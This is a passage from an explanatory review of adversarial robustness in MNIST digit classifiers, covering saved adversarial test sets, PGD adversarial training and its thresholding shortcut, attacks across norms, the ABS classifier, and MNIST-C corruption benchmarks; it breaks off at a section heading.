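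In early experiments, networks retrained on adversarial digits did much better on saved ones. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, saved 1,203 adversarial digits that had all fooled their convolutional network. They then retrained three versions of the network on one-step adversarial examples, using a different norm to limit the changes for each version. The version trained on single-pixel changes classified 33.83% of the saved digits correctly, the L2 version 76.55% and the L-infinity version 79.96%.

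The original network scored 0% only because Shaham and colleagues had kept just the digits it misread. Almost any retraining will correct some of those errors. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) trained a LeNet further on clean digits and on slightly shifted, blurred and noisy copies, with no adversarial examples. Its accuracy on a saved set of FGSM digits rose from 0% to 56.93%. The two studies used different networks and attacks, but some of the improvement that Shaham and colleagues measured may have had nothing to do with adversarial training.

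Shaham and colleagues also generated new FGSM digits against each retrained network, and all three were harder to fool than the original. This is better evidence than the saved set because the attack used the new weights. However, it was still a one-step attack on networks trained with one-step attacks, and gradient masking arises in this situation. PGD would have been a stricter check, but it didn't become the standard test until 2017.

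In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), Rozsa, Rudd and Boult built a test set of 70,000 held-out images, 5,000 from each of 14 types of attack. They computed the images on three separately trained LeNets, so no network was guaranteed to misclassify the whole set. These networks misclassified 64.21% of the images on average. If a third of the images were computed on each network, and each network misclassified all of its own, then it also misclassified about 46% of those computed on the other two.

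Fine-tuning on FGSM digits reduced the error rate to 31.06%, and fine-tuning on a more varied collection reduced it to 14.85%. Rozsa and colleagues made that collection with their "hot/cold" method, which pushes an image towards a chosen wrong digit and away from the correct one. But variants of this method also produced 12 of the 14 types of test image, which favoured the networks fine-tuned on its images. Rozsa and colleagues also did not attack the fine-tuned networks again, so the 14.85% is an error rate on images designed to fool the networks before fine-tuning.

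### Do adversarial digits survive a scanner?

Graese and colleagues asked whether someone could alter the amount on a paper cheque with adversarial digits. They printed and scanned an image to see what distortions this caused, then simulated those distortions on 10,000 FGSM digits that had all fooled their LeNet. After a one-pixel shift, the network classified 65.29% of the digits correctly. It classified 79.68% correctly after a combination of shifting, noise, blur, cropping and resizing, and 99.24% after thresholding alone. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

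The results don't support such a broad conclusion. Graese and colleagues had increased ε for each digit only until the network misread it, so the digits barely fooled the network and a slight disturbance could undo the error. The attack also didn't account for scanning. Athalye and colleagues describe how an attacker can do so, by averaging the gradient over many random distortions to find a change that works under most of them. If a step such as thresholding has no useful gradient, the attacker can apply it as usual but compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Graese and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who submits a digital file directly avoids the scanner.

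### Who decides how hard the set is?

The maker of a test set can choose almost any level of difficulty. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) report adjusting the attack settings by hand until each network's accuracy was above 40% but at least 30% lower than on clean images. They needed a mixture of images that a network would misread and images that it would read correctly, because they were studying how software testers with limited computing time should choose which adversarial images to run first.

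On MNIST, Rahman and Eisty's FGSM set reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, from 96.56% to 58.17%. Another set reduced a VGG-16 network's accuracy from 99.35% to 60.98%. Each set was tuned for its own network, so the similar results don't show that the two networks are about equally robust. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in MNIST's format, the sets missed the 30% target, and accuracy fell by only about 17 to 20 percentage points.

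This tuning suits a study of test selection, but the resulting accuracies don't measure robustness. Rahman and Eisty also retrained the networks on selected adversarial images and tested them on a held-back tenth of the same saved set. With images chosen by their method, the ResNet-20's accuracy on held-back FGSM digits rose by 16 to 24 percentage points, while the VGG-16's fell by 10 to 28. Like the experiments of 2015 and 2016, this test did not measure how the retrained networks would do against new attacks.

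### Recent checks on PGD

Computing a fresh attack for every model avoids the transfer problem, but the result still depends on the attack's settings. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST using 20-step PGD with three restarts and kept the worst result for each image. A network trained against changes of up to 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 72.98% at that limit but only 8.35% at 0.2. A network trained at 0.2 scored 75.26% at 0.1 and 68.24% at 0.2. A test set saved at 0.1 could therefore make two networks look almost equal when they differ by about 60 percentage points at 0.2.

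Durgule also argues that the loss recorded during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, because it followed similar curves for these two networks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar. The large gap appears only at 0.2. Durgule considered 20 steps sufficient because the loss had levelled off, but that only shows that one run has stopped improving, and the MNIST challenge showed how many errors further runs can find.

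Restarts seem to affect a model's measured robustness more than its rank. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two image model designs on photographs. Using three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate, but the same design remained more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of features) by their response to 10-step PGD. The rankings with one restart and with five were nearly identical, with a rank correlation above 0.97. Both papers computed the attacks separately for each model, so their results don't show that rankings from a shared file are reliable, since the choice of source model for such a file can reverse the order.

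### What saved sets are good for

Testing a classifier on a saved set takes far less computation than running a fresh attack. Running 100 PGD steps with 50 restarts on all 10,000 test digits takes 50 million gradient calculations for each new model, while a saved set needs only 10,000 predictions. A saved set also works on classifiers that have no gradients, and it can reveal gradient masking.

Saved test sets also make results easier to check. Two laboratories that both report "PGD at 0.3" may have used different losses or different numbers of steps or restarts, but with a shared file they test the same images. Anyone can confirm that each pixel stays within the budget, and can ask people whether they still see the original digit. Mądry and colleagues hoped that later work on defences would adopt a similar contest format, partly because it would make results easier to reproduce and compare.

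A low score on a saved adversarial set is informative wherever the set came from. If a classifier misreads 40% of digits that people can still read, its robust accuracy at that perturbation budget is at most 60%, and no later attack can raise it. A high score needs to be checked with a new attack on the classifier itself, because the saved examples may have been made to fool a different model. Fixed sets of corrupted digits such as MNIST-C don't have this problem, because their blurs and shifts don't depend on the model.

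## Did adversarial training produce a robust digit classifier?

The network behind the MNIST challenge still labelled 88% of test digits correctly after years of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. An ordinary network scores about 0% under such attacks. But attackers could fool the challenge network on almost every digit by changing a few pixels completely instead of every pixel slightly. Much of the network's success came from a shortcut that suits nearly black-and-white images and fails when the changes are slightly larger than those used in training.

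### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ].

S is the set of allowed changes, here all changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Finding the inner maximum amounts to attacking the network, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. This objective is attractive because it isn't tied to a particular attack. If the loss on a digit stays low for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed on that digit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

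Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a network of this kind, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD and updated the weights using the gradient at the altered images. According to Danskin's theorem, such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for their network, but its loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

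The network's robustness depended on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network of the same size on FGSM digits, it labelled 99.9% of new FGSM digits correctly but none of the PGD digits, and its clean accuracy fell to 92.9%. They think FGSM produces such a narrow range of images that the network can learn to recognise them. The PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and scored at least 95% against every transfer attack they tried. Its accuracy was 94.0% against PGD with a loss based on the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its robustness was not limited to the loss used in training.

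### The thresholding shortcut

Thresholding alone can undo most L-infinity changes to an MNIST digit. With a budget of 0.3, background pixels stay at or below 0.3 and full-ink pixels at or above 0.7, so a cut-off at 0.5 restores both. This stops working at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn the whole image grey.

Real digits also have grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, and thresholding doesn't protect these.

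| Original pixel | Range with a budget of 0.3 | Result of a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | always 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | always 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | attacker can choose |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | attacker can choose |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 1 | always 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1 | always 1 |

The attacker controls every pixel that starts between 0.2 and 0.8, about 47 in an average image. Thresholding magnifies these changes, since a pixel that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from 0 to 1 after thresholding. Carlini and Wagner needed to change only 8.5 pixels on average to fool an ordinary network, although they could choose pixels from the whole image. Flipping pixels on the edge of a stroke mostly makes the stroke slightly thicker or thinner.

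*Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested this shortcut by thresholding the input to a network trained without adversarial examples. A many-step version of FGSM caused at most 11.4% errors at 0.3, so the network looked about as robust as the adversarially trained one. But when Schott and colleagues tested their own thresholded network harder, with a large collection of attacks, its accuracy fell to 64%.

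Adversarial training led the challenge network to a similar solution without anyone programming it. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on a rescaled copy of the image in which every pixel below a cut-off becomes 0. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the three filters of the challenge's originally secret network as approximately

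0.6·max(0, x − 0.3), 1.34·max(0, x − 0.3) and 0.86·max(0, x − 0.7).

If an attacker raises a background pixel from 0 to 0.3, all three outputs stay at 0. If the attacker lowers a full-ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, the second output drops from 0.94 to 0.54, which is still easy to tell from background. The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 are the furthest the attacker could move background and full-ink pixels during training.

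Mądry and colleagues also tried to build the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test digit, so the learned filters are not a sufficient defence. This may be because they still let through changes to the ink, which the later layers must handle. A strict cut-off at 0.5 also removes changes to full-ink pixels, which may be why it works better on its own.

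### Attacks in other norms

Schott and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network with three simpler classifiers: an ordinary convolutional network, a convolutional network with thresholded input, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They used gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD, versions of these that estimate gradients from the model's outputs, transfer attacks, random noise, and attacks that need only the model's predicted labels.

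The table gives accuracy against all the attacks combined. Each figure in brackets is the median distance, which is the size of change at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Thresholded network | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
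| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |

The adversarially trained network did best in L-infinity and worst in L0, where changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the digits. Even random salt-and-pepper noise fooled it at a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. The learned filters may explain this weakness. When a background pixel goes from 0 to 1, a change that training never included, it passes both cut-offs and reaches the later layers as strongly as real ink.

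Thresholding has a similar drawback in L2. With a budget of 1.5, the squared pixel changes can add up to 2.25. Changing a pixel from 0 to 1 uses 1 of this, so an attacker can make two such changes against an ordinary network. Against a thresholded network, the attacker only has to raise the pixel to 0.5, which uses 0.25, and can therefore change nine pixels. Raising a pixel from 0.4 to 0.5 uses just 0.01.

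Schott and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network had overfitted to L-infinity and was as easy to fool in the other norms as an undefended network. This overstates its weakness in L2, where it kept 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for the undefended network. They also wrote that it did not perform much better than thresholding. The two had equal median L-infinity distances, but at a distance of 0.3 the adversarially trained network was 24 percentage points more accurate. Tramèr and Boneh consider "overfitting" a somewhat unfair description, since the network does what its designers trained it to do.

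### Why PGD missed the weakness in L2

In L2, PGD failed to produce adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, although changes that large can alter the digit people see. Mądry and colleagues suspected gradient masking. In tests by Schott and colleagues at a budget of 1.5, no gradient-based attack reduced the network's accuracy below 88%, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, reduced it to 37%.

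Tramèr and Boneh trace this gap to the learned filters. For a background pixel, the filters' three outputs stay at 0 until the pixel passes 0.3, so their slope below that threshold is also 0. An L2 attacker has enough budget to push some pixels past 0.3, but the gradient barely indicates which ones. Along the directions Tramèr and Boneh plotted, the loss looked like a staircase, and an attack that doesn't use gradients can cross the flat sections.

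The same filters don't mask the gradients PGD needs for an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3, because the attack can't push a background pixel past the first cut-off or a full-ink pixel below the second. Almost no filter output switches on or off during the attack, and the loss is flat but smooth enough for PGD to follow. This is why PGD results for the same network can be reliable in one norm and misleading in another.

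### Noise that the network labels as a digit

Schott and colleagues tried to make images that contain no digit but receive a confident label. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of a chosen label to 90%. Both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one labelled unrecognisable images as 1s with at least 90% confidence. The published evidence is a few pictures, which show that such images exist but not how common they are.

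The min-max objective constrains the network's answers only within 0.3 per pixel of real digits, so it gives no protection against random noise, which lies far outside that region. The usual last step of a classifier makes the problem worse, because it turns ten scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. Suppose an image fits every digit badly, with values of e⁻¹⁰⁰ for a 1, e⁻¹¹⁰ for a 7, and far less for the rest. Dividing by the total still gives the 1 a probability of more than 99.99%.

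### Classifying by redrawing

In response, Schott and colleagues designed a classifier that tries to redraw an image as each of the ten digits and compares the results. They called the method analysis by synthesis (ABS). It works as follows:

1. For each digit, train a separate variational autoencoder on images of that digit only. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that draws an image from a code.
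2. Given a new image x, search for the code that lets each decoder draw it best. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit, picks the best one and improves it with 50 gradient steps. It doesn't use the encoder, because an attacker could fool that like any other network.
3. Score each digit by how closely its best drawing matches the image and how typical the code is.
4. Choose the digit with the highest score and convert the scores into probabilities.

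With G for the decoder of digit y and z for a code, the score in the third step is

ℓ(x, y) = max over z of [ −‖G(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − D(z) ] + C.

Here σ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates, D(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less typical, and C is a constant. The score approximates the logarithm of the image's likelihood, which is how probable the image would be if it showed digit y.

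Because the score depends on distance, a small L2 change to the image can only change the score slightly. Suppose an image of a 3 is at a distance of 4 from the best drawing of a 3 and 6 from the best drawing of an 8, and both codes are equally typical. A change of size r can increase the distance to the 3 to at most 4 + r and reduce the distance to the 8 to no less than 6 − r, so the classifier can't choose 8 unless r is at least 1.

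Schott and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate, for each test digit, a distance within which the answer should not change. The average was 0.69 in L2. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed 0.48. The ABS figure is not quite guaranteed, because it assumes the search finds the best possible drawing for each wrong digit.

The last step handles images that resemble no digit. The model calculates

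p(y | x) = (e^(αℓ(x, y)) + η) / Σ (e^(αℓ(x, c)) + η),

where the sum runs over all ten digits c, α is a scale learned from data and η is a small positive constant. If all ten exponentials are tiny compared with η, every digit gets a probability of about 10%. In the example with e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e⁻¹¹⁰, the 1 would no longer get a confident label. Schott and colleagues report that ABS did not label noise confidently. Adding η to an ordinary network did not help, so the redrawing matters as well.

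### How robust was ABS?

ABS did much better than the adversarially trained network against L2 and L0 attacks, but almost as badly as an ordinary network against L-infinity attacks. Schott and colleagues therefore tested a variant, Binary ABS, which thresholds each image at 0.5 before redrawing it and slightly rescales the ten scores.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
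|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

ABS is weak against L-infinity attacks because it uses L2 distance. Changing every pixel by 0.23 can move an image by up to 6.4 in L2 distance, nearly three times the median distance at which L2 attacks fooled the model. Thresholding removes most of that change but lets L2 attacks succeed with smaller changes, as it did for the ordinary network. The paper claims state-of-the-art results in all three norms, but they come from two different models.

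The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the chosen budget. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network has 88% accuracy and Binary ABS has 77%. But the adversarially trained network drops to 50% at 0.34, while Binary ABS doesn't drop to 50% until 0.44. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. Mądry and colleagues saw the same sudden drop and suggest that the learned cut-offs fit the training budget too exactly. At 0.35, hundreds of background pixels can pass the 0.3 cut-off, and their small contributions add up.

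ABS was hard to test because calculating a gradient through its search takes a lot of computation. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients from the model's outputs and designed an attack for ABS that moves the image 1% at a time towards the best drawing of the most likely wrong digit. This attack alone left 85% accuracy in L2, so it was slightly weaker than the Boundary Attack, which left 83%. They published the model and invited others to attack it.

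A later attack, introduced in *Sparse-RS* (2020), found more errors using a random search that needs only the model's outputs. To change 12 pixels, the attacker picks 12 at random and sets each to 0 or 1. The attacker then repeatedly swaps some of them for other pixels and keeps the swaps that reduce the correct digit's lead, swapping fewer at a time as the search goes on. With 10,000 queries and five restarts, this reduced accuracy to 45% for ABS and 49% for Binary ABS.

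These figures come from 100 digits, so each could be off by about ten percentage points. That error is too small to explain the drop from 78% and 82%, though part of the drop may reflect a change in the baseline. *Sparse-RS* cites a 2019 version of the ABS paper, with accuracies of 69% and 77% under the pointwise attack. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) also gives 45% for ABS at the same budget, but it may be repeating the earlier result. The new figures also don't show how far ABS is still ahead of an ordinary network in L0, because the ordinary network's 19% was measured with the weaker pointwise attack.

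A proof would settle such doubts for the changes it covers. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) describes a classifier that takes a vote over many copies of a digit, each reduced to 45 randomly chosen pixels. An altered pixel appears in about 45 of every 784 copies, so it can change at most 5.7% of the votes. If the winning digit's lead is large enough, no change to a given number of pixels can reverse the result. This guarantee applies only to L0 and does not cover a faint change to the whole image.

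### Training against several norms at once

A natural remedy is to include all the norms in adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh used the same network design as Mądry and colleagues and added the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. With an L1 budget of 10, an attacker can switch ten pixels from 0 to 1 or spread the same total change over more pixels. They trained a separate network for each norm and two more on all three norms. For one of these two, they used only the most damaging of the three altered versions of each digit (the "max" strategy), and for the other they used all three versions (the "average" strategy).

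They tested each network on 1,000 digits with both gradient-based attacks and attacks that use only the network's answers. In the last column of the table, a digit counts as correct only if the network withstood every attack in all three norms.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
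| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training on all three norms worked much better than training on one, but the better of the two networks still failed on almost half the digits. If a network matched the best specialist in every norm and its errors fell on the same digits each time, it would score 71.8% in the last column.

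Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. Both networks trained on all three norms learned to threshold their input. This protected them in L-infinity but hid useful gradients from the L1 and L2 attacks used in training, so the training loss was low even where the networks were vulnerable. In L2, PGD left the "max" network with 75.7% accuracy, whereas the Boundary Attack reduced it to 59.7%. Tramèr and Boneh point out that training on strong multi-step attacks, not only one-step attacks, can cause masking.

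Training on L2 alone did not lead to thresholding, which is surprising because thresholding would have lowered the training loss further. Against PGD in L2, the network trained only on L-infinity scored 78.1%, while the network trained on L2 scored 74.7%. Against the Boundary Attack, the L-infinity network scored 14.0% and the L2 network 81.7%. L2 training had produced a worse solution to its own optimization problem, which made the network far more robust.

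Tramèr and Boneh also asked whether some conflict between norms is unavoidable. They built an artificial task with two labels, + and −. Each example has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An L1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature. An L-infinity attacker can't reverse the strong feature, but can shift every weak feature enough to reverse its correlation with the label.

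After the L-infinity attack, a + example usually has a strong feature that points to + and weak features that lean towards −. A − example after the L1 attack has exactly the same pattern. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, and accuracy against these two attacks averages 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. This proves that such conflicts can exist, but it doesn't prove that there is one for digits. People can read many of the digits altered under each of these norms, and the masking in the trained networks suggests that a better training method could improve on 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh left that as an open problem and argued that researchers should keep MNIST as a benchmark for it.

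Attackers can also combine different kinds of changes. When *Ensemble Adversarial Training* combined a 20-degree rotation with a many-step L-infinity attack, the accuracy of both the thresholded and the adversarially trained network fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused an error rate under 5%. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both networks' accuracy below 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L-infinity changes and on rotations and shifts, using the more damaging of the two for each digit. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker could choose either kind for each digit, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine both on the same digit. The combined attack did more damage even though it had to split the permitted amount of change between the two kinds, for example by using half the permitted rotation and shift with half the permitted change per pixel.

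## How do digit classifiers cope with blur, shifts and other ordinary damage?

A network that classifies 99% of clean digits correctly can still make many errors when the images are blurred, shifted or damaged in other ordinary ways. On MNIST, the best-known defences against adversarial attacks often make this problem worse. Most of the evidence comes from MNIST-C, a set of 15 corruptions that Mu and Gilmer published in 2019.

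### How MNIST-C was built

Mu and Gilmer modelled their test set on ImageNet-C, a collection of damaged photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions from earlier work and kept 15, choosing ones that lowered the accuracy of various models, left the digit readable, resembled something that could happen outside a laboratory, and added a kind of failure the others did not cover. To judge the last criterion, they trained networks on many combinations of the 31 corruptions and avoided keeping several that affected the networks in much the same way.

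Shot noise and impulse noise imitate faults in an image sensor. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, and motion blur smears the digit along a random line. Four corruptions shear, scale, rotate or shift the digit. Brightness lightens the image, and fog covers it with haze. Spatter adds blotches, and two other corruptions draw a dotted line or a zigzag across the digit. The stripe corruption inverts the pixels in a vertical band through the centre, and Canny edges replaces the digit with its outlines.

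Mu and Gilmer tuned the severity of each corruption until it exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks while people could still read the digit. Accuracies on MNIST-C therefore don't estimate how often a network would fail on real scanned forms. Mu and Gilmer judged readability by inspecting the images themselves, not by asking a panel to label them. They write that networks remain far below human performance on MNIST-C, but they did not measure it.

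### Results on the 15 corruptions

Mu and Gilmer report that an ordinary convolutional network had 99.22% accuracy on clean digits but averaged 91.21% across the clean test set and 15 corrupted versions of it. On the corrupted versions alone, its mean accuracy was 90.68%, so its error rate was about twelve times as high as on clean digits.

They also tested three adversarially trained networks. One followed the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other two shared a second design, but one was trained on PGD examples and the other on examples drawn by a generator network. The remaining models were ABS, which classifies a digit by redrawing it, and a capsule network, in which groups of units jointly encode a part of the image and its position. The reported means for all five, again including clean digits, ranged from 77.60% to 82.46%, lower than the ordinary network's.

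The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third column shows the lowest and highest results of the three adversarially trained networks.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4–98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1–98.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 50.3–57.5 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 93.9–94.7 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
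| Motion blur | 93.7 | 92.4–93.5 | 90.6 | 82.5 |
| Shear | 97.7 | 97.0–97.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.9–92.3 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| Rotation | 93.7 | 91.5–92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 10.4–44.6 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| Shift | 56.3 | 53.8–60.4 | 63.7 | 50.2 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5–80.2 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 50.1–65.2 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| Spatter | 97.8 | 95.6–96.0 | 98.1 | 95.2 |
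| Dotted line | 98.1 | 88.9–93.2 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Zigzag | 91.8 | 70.1–82.1 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8–82.6 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Mean of the 15 | 90.7 | 77.5–80.0 | 76.1 | 81.4 |

Shifts and edge drawings accounted for 55% of the ordinary network's errors. On the other 13 corruptions, the network misclassified just under 5% of the digits on average.

The ordinary network did best of the six models on only four corruptions: motion blur, rotation, stripe and fog. It had the highest mean accuracy because its accuracy never collapsed as the others' did. ABS did best on impulse noise, brightness, dotted lines and zigzags, but it correctly classified fewer than a quarter of the striped digits. That may be because ABS uses L2 distance to compare an image with digits it has redrawn, and no drawing of a digit contains a wide inverted band. All three adversarially trained networks beat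 the ordinary one on edge drawings by at least 12 percentage points.

### Why brightness defeats the defended networks

One adversarially trained network correctly classified 10.36% of the brightened digits, about what it would score by giving every image the same label. Mu and Gilmer are not surprised that such networks do badly on MNIST-C, because adversarial training on MNIST leads to the thresholding shortcut. This shortcut relies on a background near 0, so if brightening lifts the background above a strict cut-off, thresholding turns the whole image white. The learned filters of the MNIST challenge network have a similar but less drastic weakness. With the background at 0.5, the second filter's output there rises from 0 to 0.27, unlike anything the later layers received in training.

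Impulse noise, which is the same as salt-and-pepper noise on greyscale images, exposes the same weakness with isolated pixels. At the mildest strength used in *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on noise-resistant networks, it replaces 3% of the pixels, half of them with white, so about 12 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels become white. These pixels pass every cut-off, as white pixels did in the tests by Schott and colleagues.

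Thresholding can't be the whole explanation, because the capsule network had no adversarial training and still scored only 19.67% on brightness. The models Mu and Gilmer compared differ in design as well as training. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, separated these effects by comparing each defended network with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. They tested the network of Mądry and colleagues, one by Wong and colleagues trained for certified accuracy, and one by Rony and colleagues adversarially trained with L2 perturbations. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent, and the means exclude clean digits.

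| Design | Training | Mean | Impulse noise | Brightness | Shift | Stripe | Fog | Canny edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Ordinary | 86.9 | 96 | 88 | 57 | 88 | 50 | 72 |
| Mądry | Adversarial, L-infinity | 75.6 | 55 | 27 | 53 | 40 | 63 | 84 |
| Wong | Ordinary | 74.3 | 91 | 34 | 45 | 41 | 23 | 63 |
| Wong | Certified | 68.6 | 65 | 11 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 68 |
| Rony | Ordinary | 89.8 | 96 | 95 | 61 | 89 | 79 | 63 |
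| Rony | Adversarial, L2 | 87.0 | 97 | 72 | 55 | 92 | 64 | 66 |

All three defences reduced accuracy on brightened digits compared with ordinary training of the same network design. The L2 defence reduced it least, which fits the thresholding explanation, since Tramèr and Boneh found that L2 training did not lead to thresholding. But Wong's design classified only 34% of brightened digits correctly even after ordinary training, so a network can depend on a dark background without any defence.

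Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network did far better on fog than their adversarially trained ones. In the matched comparison, however, adversarial training raised the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' design on fog from 50% to 63%, so much of the gap that Mu and Gilmer found may come from differences in network design. The advantage on edge drawings, by contrast, appears in all three pairs.

In these pairs, adversarial training lowers average accuracy on MNIST-C by 3 to 11 percentage points. Mu and Gilmer note that earlier work found the opposite effect on CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged colour photographs.

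### Relative mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of accuracies gives most weight to the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed dividing a model's error on each corruption by the error of a fixed baseline model. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error. They also proposed a relative version, which compares how much the two models' errors increase:

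relative CE = (E_c − E_clean) / (B_c − B_clean).

Here E is the tested model's error rate, B is the baseline's, and c is the corruption. The relative mean corruption error (relative mCE) is the average over all corruptions, usually written as a percentage. The baseline scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to credit a model whose accuracy declines gently, even if it makes more errors on clean images.

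Mu and Gilmer used their ordinary network as the baseline. Its error rate was 0.78% on clean digits and 2.68% on brightened ones. For the network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the error rates were 1.60% and 55.36%. Its relative error for brightness is therefore

(55.36 − 1.60) / (2.68 − 0.78) = 53.76 / 1.90 = 28.3, or about 2,830%.

For shifts, the same calculation gives 44.65 / 42.89, or 104%. The network lost similar amounts of accuracy to shifts and brightness, but brightness counts 27 times as much because it hardly affected the baseline. The network's relative mCE, averaged over all 15 corruptions, is 449%. Without brightness it would be about 279%. ABS, which classifies brightened digits well, scores 234%. The network trained on generated examples has nearly the same mean accuracy as ABS but scores 497%.

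The relative measure also doesn't count the errors a model makes on clean digits. A program that answers "1" for every image gets about 90% of digits wrong, but corruption can't increase its errors, so its relative mCE is a perfect 0%.

Zhang (2026) tested RECAP, a classifier that feeds each image into a fixed random network, rounds the activity of every unit to one of eight levels, and records which pairs of units share a level. It then picks the digit whose stored pattern of pairs overlaps most with that of the new image. RECAP's accuracy declined less on damaged digits than that of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with a relative mCE of 34.1% compared with 99.9%. But RECAP misread 11.7% of clean digits and ResNet-18 only 0.9%, so the relative scores don't establish which classifier reads more damaged digits correctly. On JPEG compression, RECAP's relative error was negative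 because it made slightly fewer errors on compressed digits than on clean ones.

Zhang's results are also not comparable with Mu and Gilmer's, although both test sets are called MNIST-C. Zhang applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to MNIST at five severities each. They include snow, frost and JPEG compression, but not shifts, stripes or edge drawings. Zhang also used a different baseline, adapted from AlexNet, an older network for classifying photographs.

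Other work on handwriting confirms that clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance on damaged characters. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested nine network designs on corrupted Tamil characters, using the mean corruption error without the relative adjustment. With the baseline set at 1.00, scores ranged from 0.75 for ConvNeXt, the best design, to 1.85 for MnasNet, the worst, even though MnasNet's clean accuracy was above 97%. Researchers also still use Mu and Gilmer's original 15 corruptions. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025), for example, uses them to test a method for estimating a network's uncertainty.

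### Does training on damaged digits help?

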